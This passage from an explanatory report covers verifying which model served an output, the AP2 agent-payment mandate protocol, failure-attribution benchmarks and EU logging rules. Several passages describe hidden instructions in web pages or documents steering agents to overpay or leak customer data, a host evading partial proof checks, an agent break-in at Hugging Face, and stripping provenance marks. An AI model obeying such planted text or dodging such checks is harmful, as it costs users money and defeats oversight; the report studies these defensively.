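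*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports the DeepProve figure, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the zkLLM figure. Solberg (2026) reports the other two in *Sable*. The systems in these rows ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so the figures show the direction of progress better than the exact size of the gains.

Generating Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and Solberg estimates the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is too expensive for every message in a busy service, but cheap for a disputed message or one that moves a large sum of money. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and the proof is about 135 megabytes, thousands of times the size of the email.

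Sable also requires the host to replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always gives the same result, because rounding in ordinary inference varies from run to run. For Qwen2.5-32B at temperature zero, this version chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For the newer Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A valid proof shows that the whole-number version ran, but the customer must still decide whether that version is good enough to count as the promised model.

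Each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the calculation, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. The proofs are therefore better suited to downloadable models, or to auditors the developer trusts.

FlashProve, which Anthropic developed, does hide the weights. As Solberg describes it, the system processes 24 passages of 1,024 tokens at a time, which takes about 220 seconds. Its speed of 111 tokens per second counts all the tokens in those passages, but by default the proof for each passage checks only whether the single token after it was the model's top choice. An optional setting checks every token of a saved reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it would not detect that the host had cut a reply short. Sable's proof covers both.

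Schemes that use less computation check only part of the calculation, so a host may be able to cheat by carefully choosing which steps to alter. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) includes a test in which a dishonest host skipped every other layer of a model. One version of the check marked only about 0.01% of the work as wrong, weighted by computation, so a random inspection would almost certainly have missed the cheating. Another version marked 98.7% as wrong. The experiment used only six prompts and a small model with 0.6 billion weights, but it shows that an auditor needs to know exactly which steps a proof covers.

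| Method | Extra cost | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | One fast pass through the model for each reply in the sample | The reference copy, the seed, and the threshold for honest variation |
| Exact re-execution | From about 2% to more than a third of the host's speed, plus a full rerun | Whoever performs the rerun, and that their hardware and software match the host's |
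| Hardware attestation | Little extra computation | The chip and its maker, the published hashes, and the physical security of the server |
| Cryptographic proof | 41 to 50 times the original computation for Sable | The proof system and its software, and that the committed weights are the promised ones |

For most companies that use downloadable models, Token-DiFR is probably the best starting point, because it takes little compute and the host needs no new hardware. Attestation is more practical for a closed model, because the customer has no reference copy. Proofs are worth the computation mainly when the parties distrust each other and a single output is valuable enough to dispute.

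### When the right model does the wrong thing

If a host fails one of these checks, the customer has evidence that the host broke its promise, but not yet evidence of what caused the harm. The promised model might have written the same email. Investigators could give that model the same prompt and documents many times, with different seeds, and count how often it disclosed the customer's data. If it did so in most runs, the host's substitution would explain little, and how the company set up the agent would matter more.

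A pass rules out the possibility that a different model produced the output, but not other causes of the agent's behavior. All four methods take the model's input as given. If a document contained a hidden instruction to forward customer data, the promised model might follow it and still pass every check. The methods also don't cover what happens after the model produces its output, so an investigator needs a record of tool calls to connect that output to the email that left the server. Alves and colleagues list signed records of external calls among EigenAI's future work.

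In the attack on Hugging Face, nobody disputed that OpenAI's research model had produced the agents' commands. Perfect proof of this would not have made the break-in acceptable. Likewise, a company could prove that the promised model wrote an email and still be unable to show that anyone had authorised the agent to send it, or that its contents were true.

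## Proving who authorised an action: the Agent Payments Protocol

Payment companies have a strong reason to want proof that someone authorised an agent's action, because someone loses money on every disputed purchase. When a person buys shoes online, the shop and the bank assume that the cardholder placed the order. If an agent places it instead, neither can tell whether the cardholder wanted those shoes, wanted different ones or knew nothing about the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a public set of rules for giving an agent signed permission to buy something and checking that permission before any money moves.

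Google no longer develops AP2 alone. In April 2026 it gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that took it over. When it handed over the protocol, Google also released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while the user is away.

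More than 60 companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, backed AP2 at its launch, according to Nicastro's *Google Pushes Standards for Agentic AI Commerce With AP2*. But the sample agents that Google published run against imitation payment services, and according to AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions*, users will fully delegate purchases to agents "in the near future". The card networks' own schemes seem to be further along. Birch (2026) reports in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live agent purchases across Europe in July, with more than 30 card issuers and merchants.

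### What the user permits, what the shop offers, what is charged

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions in web pages from misleading an agent. They therefore treat the agent as a possible attacker and have other parties check what it does. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the user to give permission on a "trusted surface", a screen run by software with no language model. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the card details and releases them only for a purchase that passes its checks.

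The permission is a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do. An open mandate sets limits without naming a particular purchase, and the agent later signs a closed mandate that ties those limits to one purchase. Each mandate is either a checkout mandate, which covers the goods and goes to the shop, or a payment mandate, which covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

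AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent buying a pair of shoes for $199. The user first approves two open mandates, one to buy a single pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" in a women's size 9 from one named shop, and one to pay that shop up to $200. Both expire after an hour, and both contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's secret key.

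The shop then makes its offer by signing a checkout that lists the shoes, the price of $199, standard shipping and 30-day returns. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate for this offer and a closed payment mandate for $199 from a card ending in 4242. Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed checkout, so neither will work for a different purchase.

The credential provider confirms that $199 is within the limit and that the right shop will receive it, then releases a payment token that stands in for the card number. The shop checks the goods against the user's permission. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout, then takes the money. The process is simpler if the user is present, because they see the final offer and approve the closed mandates directly.

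| Document | Who signs it | What it can prove later |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates | The user, or the agent's provider on the user's behalf | The user permitted this pair from this shop for up to $200 within the hour |
| Checkout | The shop | The shop offered these shoes at $199 with 30-day returns |
| Closed mandates | The agent | The agent accepted that offer and asked to pay $199 |
| Checkout receipt | The shop | The shop accepted or rejected the order |
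| Payment receipt | The payment processor | The payment succeeded or failed |

The first row covers two versions of AP2. In one, a bank or another outside body issues the user a digital credential, and the user's approval produces a signature with that credential's key. In the other, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. A shop may accept either. But if the user later denies having approved anything, the second kind of mandate proves only that the agent's provider vouched for the approval, and the provider may be the user's opponent in the dispute.

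Spending limits also need care when an agent may buy repeatedly. The $200 limit applies to each payment, so permission for twelve monthly purchases could cost the user $2,400. AP2 has a separate budget limit for this, which a payment of amount *a* meets if

a + (total already spent) ≤ budget

With a budget of $1,000, the agent could buy five pairs at $199, for a total of $995, and the sixth would fail. Whoever applies this test has to keep a running total. The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but one example writes $100.50 as 100.50. A program that read the shoe buyer's limit of 20,000 cents as dollars would set the limit at $20,000 instead of $200.

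### Three disputes over a pair of shoes

Suppose the agent tries to pay $240. The credential provider has to refuse and return a signed error, so nobody loses money. If the provider pays anyway, the records show permission for $200 and a charge of $240. The user has a strong claim to a refund, and the provider has a poor defence because it skipped a required check. The provider should bear the loss, but no rule in AP2 makes it do so. Version 0.2 leaves dispute resolution outside its scope. Version 0.1 has a table of evidence for common disputes, but describes it as a guide and leaves each payment network to set its own liability terms.

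An agent could also overspend without breaking the $200 limit. If the user had permitted two shops, the agent could order a $199 pair from each at almost the same moment. Both orders would carry valid signatures, and the user would pay $398. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse a permission unless it has a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt, but this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a possible attacker. The documentation suggests having ordinary software guard the agent's signing key. The credential provider could also spot the duplicate, but AP2 allows rather than requires it to reject the second payment. Since both shops acted properly, the loss should fall on the agent's provider or the credential provider, but AP2 does not specify which.

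In the second dispute, the shop changes the goods. If it alters the checkout after the agent has signed, the hash no longer matches and the payment should fail. If it takes the payment and then posts a cheaper pair, its signature proves what it promised, so it should bear the loss. AP2's checkout receipt contains the order number and whether the order succeeded, but nothing about delivery, so the user would need photographs, the returned shoes or the carrier's records to prove what was in the box.

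A dishonest shop could also list a different shoe under the same product code. The order would pass, because the shop itself checks the goods against the user's permission by comparing product codes. The product's title in the user's mandate might expose the switch if someone kept a copy. AP2 names only the shop and the agent as possible sources of the checkout mandate, and it does not specify how long they must keep it or how a user could obtain it.

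The third dispute is the hardest. Suppose the user permits any of four pairs of shoes, and a review page contains hidden text telling AI agents that the $199 pair is the only safe choice. The agent buys that pair, although a $120 pair on the list would have suited the user better. The pair it bought is on the list, the price is under the limit and every signature is valid.

AP2 limits the damage the hidden text can do. The text could not make the agent buy a laptop or pay a stranger, and the user can lose at most $200. But within that limit all the evidence favours the shop, so the user will probably bear the loss unless the card network, the agent's provider or the law offers a remedy.

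This is fair to a shop that had nothing to do with the text. A shop that planted the text should refund the user, but AP2's records do not include the pages the agent read. The user would need a log of what the agent retrieved, and the agent's provider may be the only party that has one.

Version 0.1 says accountability should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the agent only if a "load bearing decision" by the agent was wrong. Choosing shoes because of hidden instructions might count, but the only example given is a fraudster who takes over an account. An agent also has no money of its own, so someone would still have to decide whether its developer or deployer should pay. Google, which builds shopping agents itself, included neither in its list of parties who should normally be accountable.

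A card company can fill part of this gap by contract. In April 2026 American Express promised to protect cardholders from charges caused by an agent's mistake. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) explains that the protection will apply in the future, and only if a registered agent has sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. The company may refuse claims where those instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" shoes. It has not published full terms, but the protection looks strongest where an agent breaks a clear limit, and AP2's checks should already prevent that. If an agent is misled but stays within its limits, it is much harder to show that it made a mistake.

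### Delegated authority beyond shopping

After the email leaked customer data, the company likewise needed to show who had allowed the agent to send it. AP2's documentation suggests that its model of mandates could apply to other actions in the future. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general design that extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token states what this user has allowed this agent to do. The paper also proposes turning instructions in ordinary language into access rules that a person can inspect.

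Payments suit this approach unusually well because software can easily compare amounts, dates and product codes. A delegation token for the email agent could likewise name the files it may open and the people it may write to, but could not easily express "disclose nothing confidential", because that rule depends on what the message means. AP2 requires anyone who adds a new kind of limit to supply a method for evaluating it, which would exclude many of the instructions people give to human assistants.

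The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026, seeking comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. NIST does not yet have a finished standard for delegating authority to an agent.

Permission is also of limited use to outsiders who do not know whose agent they are dealing with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. Each identifier would link to information about the system, including whom to contact if it malfunctions, which could help victims like RubyGems. The key in an AP2 mandate shows that the agent the user approved also signed the purchase, but it does not by itself name the company behind the agent. AP2's limits are meant to hold even for an agent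 nobody trusts, so the protocol leaves such identification to the wider shopping system.

The card networks rely more on registration. Visa has a directory that helps merchants distinguish verified agents from other automated traffic, and Mastercard lets only registered agents pay through its scheme. Birch welcomes these measures but argues that they show only that a network has registered the agent. They do not provide legally recognised proof, usable outside that network, of who the agent acts for and what that person authorised.

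Mastercard and Google have tried to supply some of the missing evidence with Verifiable Intent, an AP2-compatible, tamper-evident record of what a consumer authorised. American Express published its own framework in October 2026, under which the card issuer would receive the customer's instructions before the purchase, but it had no live integrations at the time. A shop that accepts several kinds of card might have to support all of these frameworks. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, is drafting a common framework that would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

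### Narrowing authority and withdrawing it

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent, which should never receive more authority than the first one had. If each agent in a chain sets a spending limit for the next, the limit that applies at the end is the lowest of them:

L = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

Suppose the user gives a personal assistant a limit of $200, and the assistant gives a specialist shoe-buying agent a limit of $150. The specialist cannot spend $160, even though the user would have allowed it. If the assistant had set a limit of $300, the user's $200 limit would still apply. Likewise, the earliest expiry time applies, and the specialist may use only the shops that appear in every mandate.

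AP2 requires the checker of a chain of mandates to collect the limits from every open mandate and test the purchase against all of them. The checker must reject the purchase if it does not recognise one of the limits. However, version 0.2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so developers who want it have to work out the details themselves.

Narrowing each permission also does not limit total spending. An assistant with permission to spend $200 could authorise two specialists to spend $150 each. Each permission would pass every check, but together the specialists could spend $300. To prevent this, one party has to add up all the payments made under the user's original permission. The credential provider is the obvious choice if all the payments go through it.

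Users also need a way to cancel a mandate they have given. AP2 relies mainly on expiry, and recommends that each mandate last only as long as its task requires. The shoe buyer's mandate would expire after an hour, but an agent waiting for concert tickets might need one that lasts for weeks. AP2 also recommends that the agent give its user a way to manage active mandates, but doesn't specify how a user would cancel one.

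Telling the agent to delete a mandate is a weak form of withdrawal, because a faulty or compromised agent could keep using it. Telling the credential provider would be safer, because it can refuse to release the payment token whatever the agent does. AP2 already allows credential providers to cancel tokens they have issued, but it defines no message for users to request this. If the user withdraws permission at 10:05 and the agent buys the shoes at 10:06, who pays may depend on when the credential provider learned of the withdrawal. A signed, timestamped acknowledgement would provide evidence of when that happened.

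If the user cancels the assistant's authority, agents further down the chain, such as the specialist, should lose theirs too. This works if the specialist has to present the whole chain of permissions for every purchase and the checker confirms that each one is still valid. The cancellation won't stop a specialist that has already exchanged its permission for a payment token, unless someone cancels the token too.

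### How much a valid signature proves

A signature on a mandate shows that someone approved it, but they may not have read or understood it. The agent drafts the mandate, so if it has misunderstood the request, it may ask the user to approve the wrong thing. Version 0.1 of the protocol includes a case in which the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the order anyway. The main evidence is then the signed order for blue shoes, which supports the shop.

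Defenders of AP2 can reply that people have always signed things they have not read, and that the trusted surface at least shows them what they are signing. Because ordinary software controls that screen, the agent cannot display red shoes and obtain a signature for blue ones. This protects well against deception at the moment of approval, but less well against haste or confusion. Version 0.1 put the agent's plain-language account of the request into the signed mandate. The limits in version 0.2 are easier for software to check, but its mandates have no standard field for such an account. Someone judging a dispute might see a limit of $200 and a list of four shoes without learning that the user wanted shoes for a marathon.

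The broader the permission, the less the signature proves. The shoe buyer's mandate permits one product from one shop, so a matching purchase is almost certainly what they wanted. A mandate covering 20 products at each of three shops permits 60 different purchases, so the signature is much weaker evidence that the user wanted any particular one. AP2 does not require an open mandate to contain any limits. A user who finds repeated approval requests annoying might agree to let the agent buy anything from anyone, and the signature would then prove little more than that they use the agent.

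Sellers and card issuers can object to vague permissions. A seller that is unsure what the user wants can ask the user to return and choose. In one of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the stage for no more than $1,000, and the seller finds three sets of seats that might qualify. The seller can show the user all three or sell the cheapest. Asking produces better evidence of what the user authorised but may lose the sale, so sellers will not always ask. A card issuer that promises to refund agents' mistakes, as American Express plans to do, has more reason to insist on clear limits.

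Proof of authority can also expose information about the user. A list of acceptable shops and products shows what else they were considering, and a spending limit shows how much more they might have paid. AP2 reduces this exposure by replacing entries in the signed mandate with hashes and revealing only the entries a checker needs. A shop can confirm that it is on the user's list without seeing its competitors' names. It also does not need the payment mandate, so it need not learn the $200 limit. However, a shop that acts as its own payment processor, which AP2 permits, can learn the limit. Shops could also link a customer's orders more easily if the agent used the same key for every purchase.

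Small developers face a different risk. If shops and wallets accept mandates only from agent providers they already trust, a new developer may have to persuade each of them separately or register with the card networks. AP2's other approach is more open, because a credential from the user's bank can authorise any agent, and the shop does not need a relationship with the agent's developer. But AP2 still allows shops to refuse agents they do not know, and they may well do so, especially if the developer could not afford to compensate anyone for its agent's mistakes.

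## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure: the Who and When experiment

A valid payment mandate can show who authorised a purchase, but not why an agent chose badly. The cause is harder to find when several agents share a task, because one agent's mistake may look harmless until another acts on it. Failure attribution means finding which agent made the decisive error, and at which step.

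Suppose a company's agents prepare an invoice for 12 chairs. The current price is $100 each, so the total should be $1,200.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the price of the chair |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens last year's price list and reports $80 |
| 3 | Calculator | Works out 12 × $80 = $960 |
| 4 | Checker | Confirms that the multiplication is right |
| 5 | Writer | Emails the customer an invoice for $960 |

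The wrong invoice leaves the company at step 5, but the writer only copied a number. The usual definition of the decisive error is counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the test. An investigator keeps everything before a step as it was, replaces the action at that step with a correct one, and lets the agents continue from there. If the task then succeeds, the step was a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest one:

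t* = min{t : the task succeeds once step t is corrected}

If the researcher had opened the current list, the same later steps would have produced $1,200. A more careful checker would also have corrected the invoice, but the researcher's mistake at step 2 came earlier, so it is the decisive error.

The definition does not always identify a single step. The planner could also have prevented the mistake by asking for this year's price. Whether that makes step 1 the root cause depends on how precise a planner's request should be. If the calculator had also made an independent error, counting 11 chairs instead of 12, correcting either error alone would leave the total wrong, so no single step would meet the definition.

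### The 2025 experiment

Who&When, a dataset released in 2025 by researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and elsewhere, tests whether a language model can find the decisive error by reading a log. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 126 of the failures came from systems that software assembled automatically and 58 from systems that people designed. The logs average 9 steps in the first group and 29 in the second, so the dataset tests models on both short and long logs.

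Three people divided up the logs and labelled each failure with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a written reason. Each was unsure about a sizeable minority of cases, and they disagreed at first about some of these. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and checked one another's work. They worked from the logs and did not rerun each task with the suspected step corrected, so the labels are careful human judgements about what would have happened.

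The experiment compared three ways of using a language model as a judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and decides whether that step contains the decisive error. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again, so a log of 29 steps takes about five decisions. Nian, Cao and colleagues report these scores for the short logs:

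| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% |

Averaged over all the original test conditions, including the long logs, the best method for naming the agent was right about 54% of the time, and a different method was best at naming the step, at about 14%. A judge that reads the whole log can identify which agent's work went wrong overall, but seems less able to locate the exact step. On the short logs, it found the step less often than random guessing would, which Jin and colleagues put at about 16%.

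Naming the agent is also easier than naming the step, since an agent may act many times in one log. If the researcher had acted at steps 2, 6 and 9, a judge that wrongly picked step 9 would still get credit for naming the right agent. That answer may do little to help a developer fix the fault.

### The best results of 2026

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent commercial models on Who&When logs. Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long ones. The best scores for naming the right step were 52% on the short logs (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39% on the long ones (Anthropic's Opus 4.8).

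The percentages imply test sets of about 63 short logs and 28 long ones. A score of 39% on the long logs is therefore 11 correct out of 28, which is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 58%. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in one fewer long log than Opus 4.8, so the ranking of the models is weak evidence of which is better.

Other researchers train a separate program for the task. *AgenTracer* trains one on examples made by replaying runs and inserting faults. Jin and colleagues' method, ReCast, feeds a log through a language model and trains a smaller network on the model's internal activations at each step. The smaller network ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the root cause. The table compares how often each approach found the exact step.

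| Approach | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32% | 19% |
| AgenTracer | 37% | 21% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |
| Best commercial model in Zheng and colleagues' test | 52% | 39% |

The first four rows come from Jin and colleagues, who used nearly all the logs, while the last comes from the smaller test sets. The gap between ReCast and the commercial models may therefore exist only because the teams used different logs. Even the best methods miss the exact step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones.

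Zheng and colleagues suggest that some of these errors occur because a model doesn't report what it has already detected. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the decisive step from the activations of small models. With Qwen 7B, the probe found the step in 48% of the short logs, while the best prompting method found it in 14%. When they strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and those that wrote the answer, the model's own score rose to 30%. However, the probe was trained on labelled logs, so it may have learned where errors tend to occur in this dataset. It also needs access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models do not have.

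Methods have scored much higher on easier tests. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each built by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the faulty step is known. ReCast found that step 91% of the time, after training on other examples from the same dataset. A random guess was right 26% of the time, compared with 6% on the long Who&When logs, which suggests there were far fewer steps to choose from. Inserted errors may also be more conspicuous than those agents make on their own. When Jin and colleagues tested ReCast on the two groups of ordinary failures in another dataset, TraceElephant, it scored 36% and 27%.

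*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, also counts near misses, because a judge that picks a step next to the error may still be useful. TraceElephant's logs record more of each run, and Zheng and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that complete records can make attribution substantially more accurate. A company that keeps complete signed logs of tool calls would therefore give a judge more information.

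Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that there is often more than one defensible answer, and finds that models do well when researchers sample several answers and compare them with several experts' views. Real logs also tend to contain more than one mistake. *CatchBench* (2026) surveys such datasets and describes one, TRAIL, in which people marked 841 errors in 148 logs, or nearly six per log. If two experts would choose different steps, a judge that matches only one of them counts as wrong half the time. Such disagreement is a good reason to be less harsh on the judges, but it also makes their answers harder to use in a dispute, because each side could find an expert to support its preferred step.

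### Rerunning the task instead of reading the log

A judge that reads a log predicts what a correction would have changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this prediction cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite an earlier finding that failures to check work are also frequent in successful runs. In the invoice example, the checker might routinely fail to check for outdated prices without causing harm, because the researcher usually opens the right list.

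Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own analysis of attacks on agents shows how misleading a simple count can be. About 85% of the successful attacks came through responses from outside services rather than local files, but about 85% of the classified tasks in the benchmark were designed to deliver attacks that way. After adjusting for the type of attack, they found no clear difference between the two routes.

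The alternative is to restore the system to the disputed step, change that step and let the agents continue. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so a single rerun may succeed or fail by chance. An investigator can run both versions many times and compare how often the task succeeds:

effect = P(success with the step corrected) − P(success with the original step)

Suppose 18 of 20 invoices come out right when the researcher opens the current list, but only 2 of 20 when it opens the old one. The effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is strong evidence that step 2 mattered. If a clearer request from the planner also produced 18 correct invoices out of 20, the reruns would show that either change would have worked, but not which agent should have acted differently.

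Several existing methods rerun tasks in this way, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported how closely the restored system matched the original. They tested this with a scripted agent whose tools were designed to fail at random. They saved the system at 24 points and made five restored copies from each. The copies from each point always agreed with each other, but they behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when the tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the saved state left out the system's position in its series of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the original.

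The test shows that agreement between copies is poor evidence of a faithful restoration, so an investigator should first rerun the task with nothing changed and compare the result with the original log. The test does not show that earlier reruns reached wrong conclusions, because the differences never changed the final score and no language model took part.

The investigator also has to undo changes to files and databases. If the researcher had also saved the $80 price in the company's product database, correcting its message would leave the wrong price there for later agents to find. The investigator would have to restore the database to its state before step 2.

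Rerunning also requires access to the model, and the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in didn't have access to the model behind most of the attack. A company that rents a model may face the same problem if the host withdraws the version the company used.

### Recovering authorship when the logs are missing

All these methods need a log, but text often ends up without one, such as when someone pastes an answer into a report or a ticketing system removes the names of the agents that contributed to it. Nian, Cao and colleagues propose implicit execution tracing, in which each agent marks its text as it writes so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part.

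Each agent has a key, which determines a pattern of small changes to the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The pattern slightly favours some tokens over others, and the favoured tokens vary with the preceding words. A reader would not notice the changes, and in tests on arithmetic and school mathematics they had no significant effect on accuracy. An auditor who holds all the keys can then score each token by how well it fits each agent's pattern. For agent *a* and a stretch of *w* tokens starting at position *t*, the auditor takes the average

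f(t, a) = (1/w) × (x_t(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a))

where x_j(a) is the score of token *j* under that agent's key. Suppose four tokens score 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5 under the researcher's key, and 0.3, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 under the writer's. The averages are 0.3 and 0, so the researcher probably wrote them. Four tokens are too few in practice, so the tests used stretches of 64. The auditor moves this window through the text and looks for places where the leading agent changes.

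Nian, Cao and colleagues tested this on conversations between four, five or six agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B and communicating in a chain, in a tree or through a central agent. The new method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 19–32% for GPT-5-mini working from the text alone. Two existing ways of marking text did nearly as well when each agent had its own key. The better one was 2 to 7 percentage points behind the new method, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving each agent its own key.

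A second test used Who&When to see whether recovered authorship could help find the cause of a failure. With intact logs, the three judging methods named the responsible agent in 33–54% of cases. After the researchers deleted the agents' names, the methods named the right agent in 21.5–24.5% of cases with tracing and 0–4% without it. The earlier 82–87% is for identifying who wrote each token, so it can't be compared directly with these figures for identifying who caused a failure.

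The comparison with 0–4% also makes tracing look better than it is. Judges without tracing scored close to zero because the names they had to give were no longer in the log. In the original experiment, choosing an agent at random was right about 29% of the time on the short logs, so even with tracing, the judges did worse than random guessing from a list of the agents. Tracing improved accuracy at finding the step by only 1 to 4 points. Nian and colleagues present this test in *Auditable Agents* as evidence that some accountability can survive the loss of logs, but they accept that tracing is no substitute for keeping them.

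Tracing also depends on every agent cooperating and nobody trying to remove or forge the marks. Translating the text into French and back reduced token accuracy by at most 2.4 points, while going through Chinese reduced it by more than 5. Deliberate rewriting is a greater threat. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) warns that passing text through a second language model can destroy such marks while preserving the meaning. Anyone who obtained another agent's key might also be able to write text that appeared to come from that agent.

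Even perfect tracing would miss the cause of the wrong invoice. The writer composed the whole email, so its key would match every word, including "$960". But the researcher made the mistake, which reached the customer because another agent copied the number.

### What such error rates permit

For debugging, a judge that finds the step half the time is useful. A developer can look at the suggested step, try a correction and rerun the task. A wrong suggestion wastes some of the developer's time but harms nobody else.

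An investigator can use the same tools to decide where to look first, especially if the tools produce a shortlist. On one group of TraceElephant logs, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in 36% of cases and placed it among its top five in 78%. Rerunning the task from five steps takes far less work than rerunning it from every step in a long log. The investigator should still examine some of the other steps, because the shortlist misses the labelled step in more than one case in five.

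None of these scores would be proof in a dispute. The most impressive, Opus 5's 82% for naming the agent in long logs, rests on 23 correct answers out of 28, so the true rate could be as low as about 64%. It is also an average over research tasks and doesn't give the probability that a judge is right about a particular invoice. A company could ask several models and submit only the answer that helped it blame its supplier. A fair procedure would require fixing the model and instructions in advance, disclosing every run, and using the result only to choose which corrections to test. Reruns from a faithfully restored system would be much better evidence, although the two sides might still disagree about what the correct action was.

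### The faulty component and the party who must answer

Attribution methods consider a limited range of causes. Jin and colleagues count only models' actions as possible root causes, and Who&When likewise attributes each failure to an agent and a step. This limit makes sense for improving agents, but it excludes much of what people do. If an employee left last year's price list in the folder marked "current", such a method would still attribute the failure to the researcher agent that opened it. If a manager had removed a checker that compared prices, there would be no step to correct, because the missing check would not appear in the log.

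Suppose instead that the company rented the researcher from a supplier whose instructions said that it did not check dates, and the company used it for invoices anyway. The supplier's component made the decisive error, but the company could more easily have prevented it and has the weaker excuse. If the supplier had promised that the researcher always used current prices, the supplier should bear more of the loss. The two cases have the same five steps in the log but differ in what each party promised, knew and could control.

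The difference between cause and responsibility is even greater in a deliberate attack. If a stranger had planted the old price on a web page to mislead agents, the researcher's decision to trust it might still be the earliest step that anyone could correct. The stranger would be the person most to blame, but would not be one of the agents. Finding that person, or the owner of an unknown agent, requires other evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that only the company that supplies the model can link an agent's session to a customer's account.

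A causal finding is therefore most useful for dividing a loss among the parties that built and ran the system. The customer who received the wrong invoice dealt with one company, and may have a claim against it no matter which agent failed. That company can then use the finding to seek repayment from its supplier, if it also meets the court's test of causation.

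## European Union law: logs as evidence and the burden of proof

The customer with the wrong invoice can recover money only if some law gives them a claim, and they may need the company's own records to prove it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes software companies pay for some kinds of harm caused by defective products and lets courts order them to hand over evidence. Many accidents involving agents fall outside one or both laws, because the system is not high-risk or the directive does not cover the loss.

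### What the AI Act requires companies to log

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once on the market, and check how it is operating. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

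Article 12 does not specify which fields to log for other high-risk systems, so the developer of an agent that screens job applicants has to decide what to record. Nian and colleagues proved that a missing field can make it impossible to check a rule later. The article also does not require a tamper-evident log, although the act's separate cybersecurity requirements may call for some protection.

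A log of inputs, outputs and tool calls may also miss what the people involved did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that such a log does not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. If a hiring agent recommends rejecting an applicant and a recruiter agrees, the log might show the recommendation and the recruiter's click, but not whether the recruiter had opened the application.

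Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. A deployer whose agent runs entirely on the provider's servers may therefore have little to keep. Both must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Companies may fall short of these rules in practice. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

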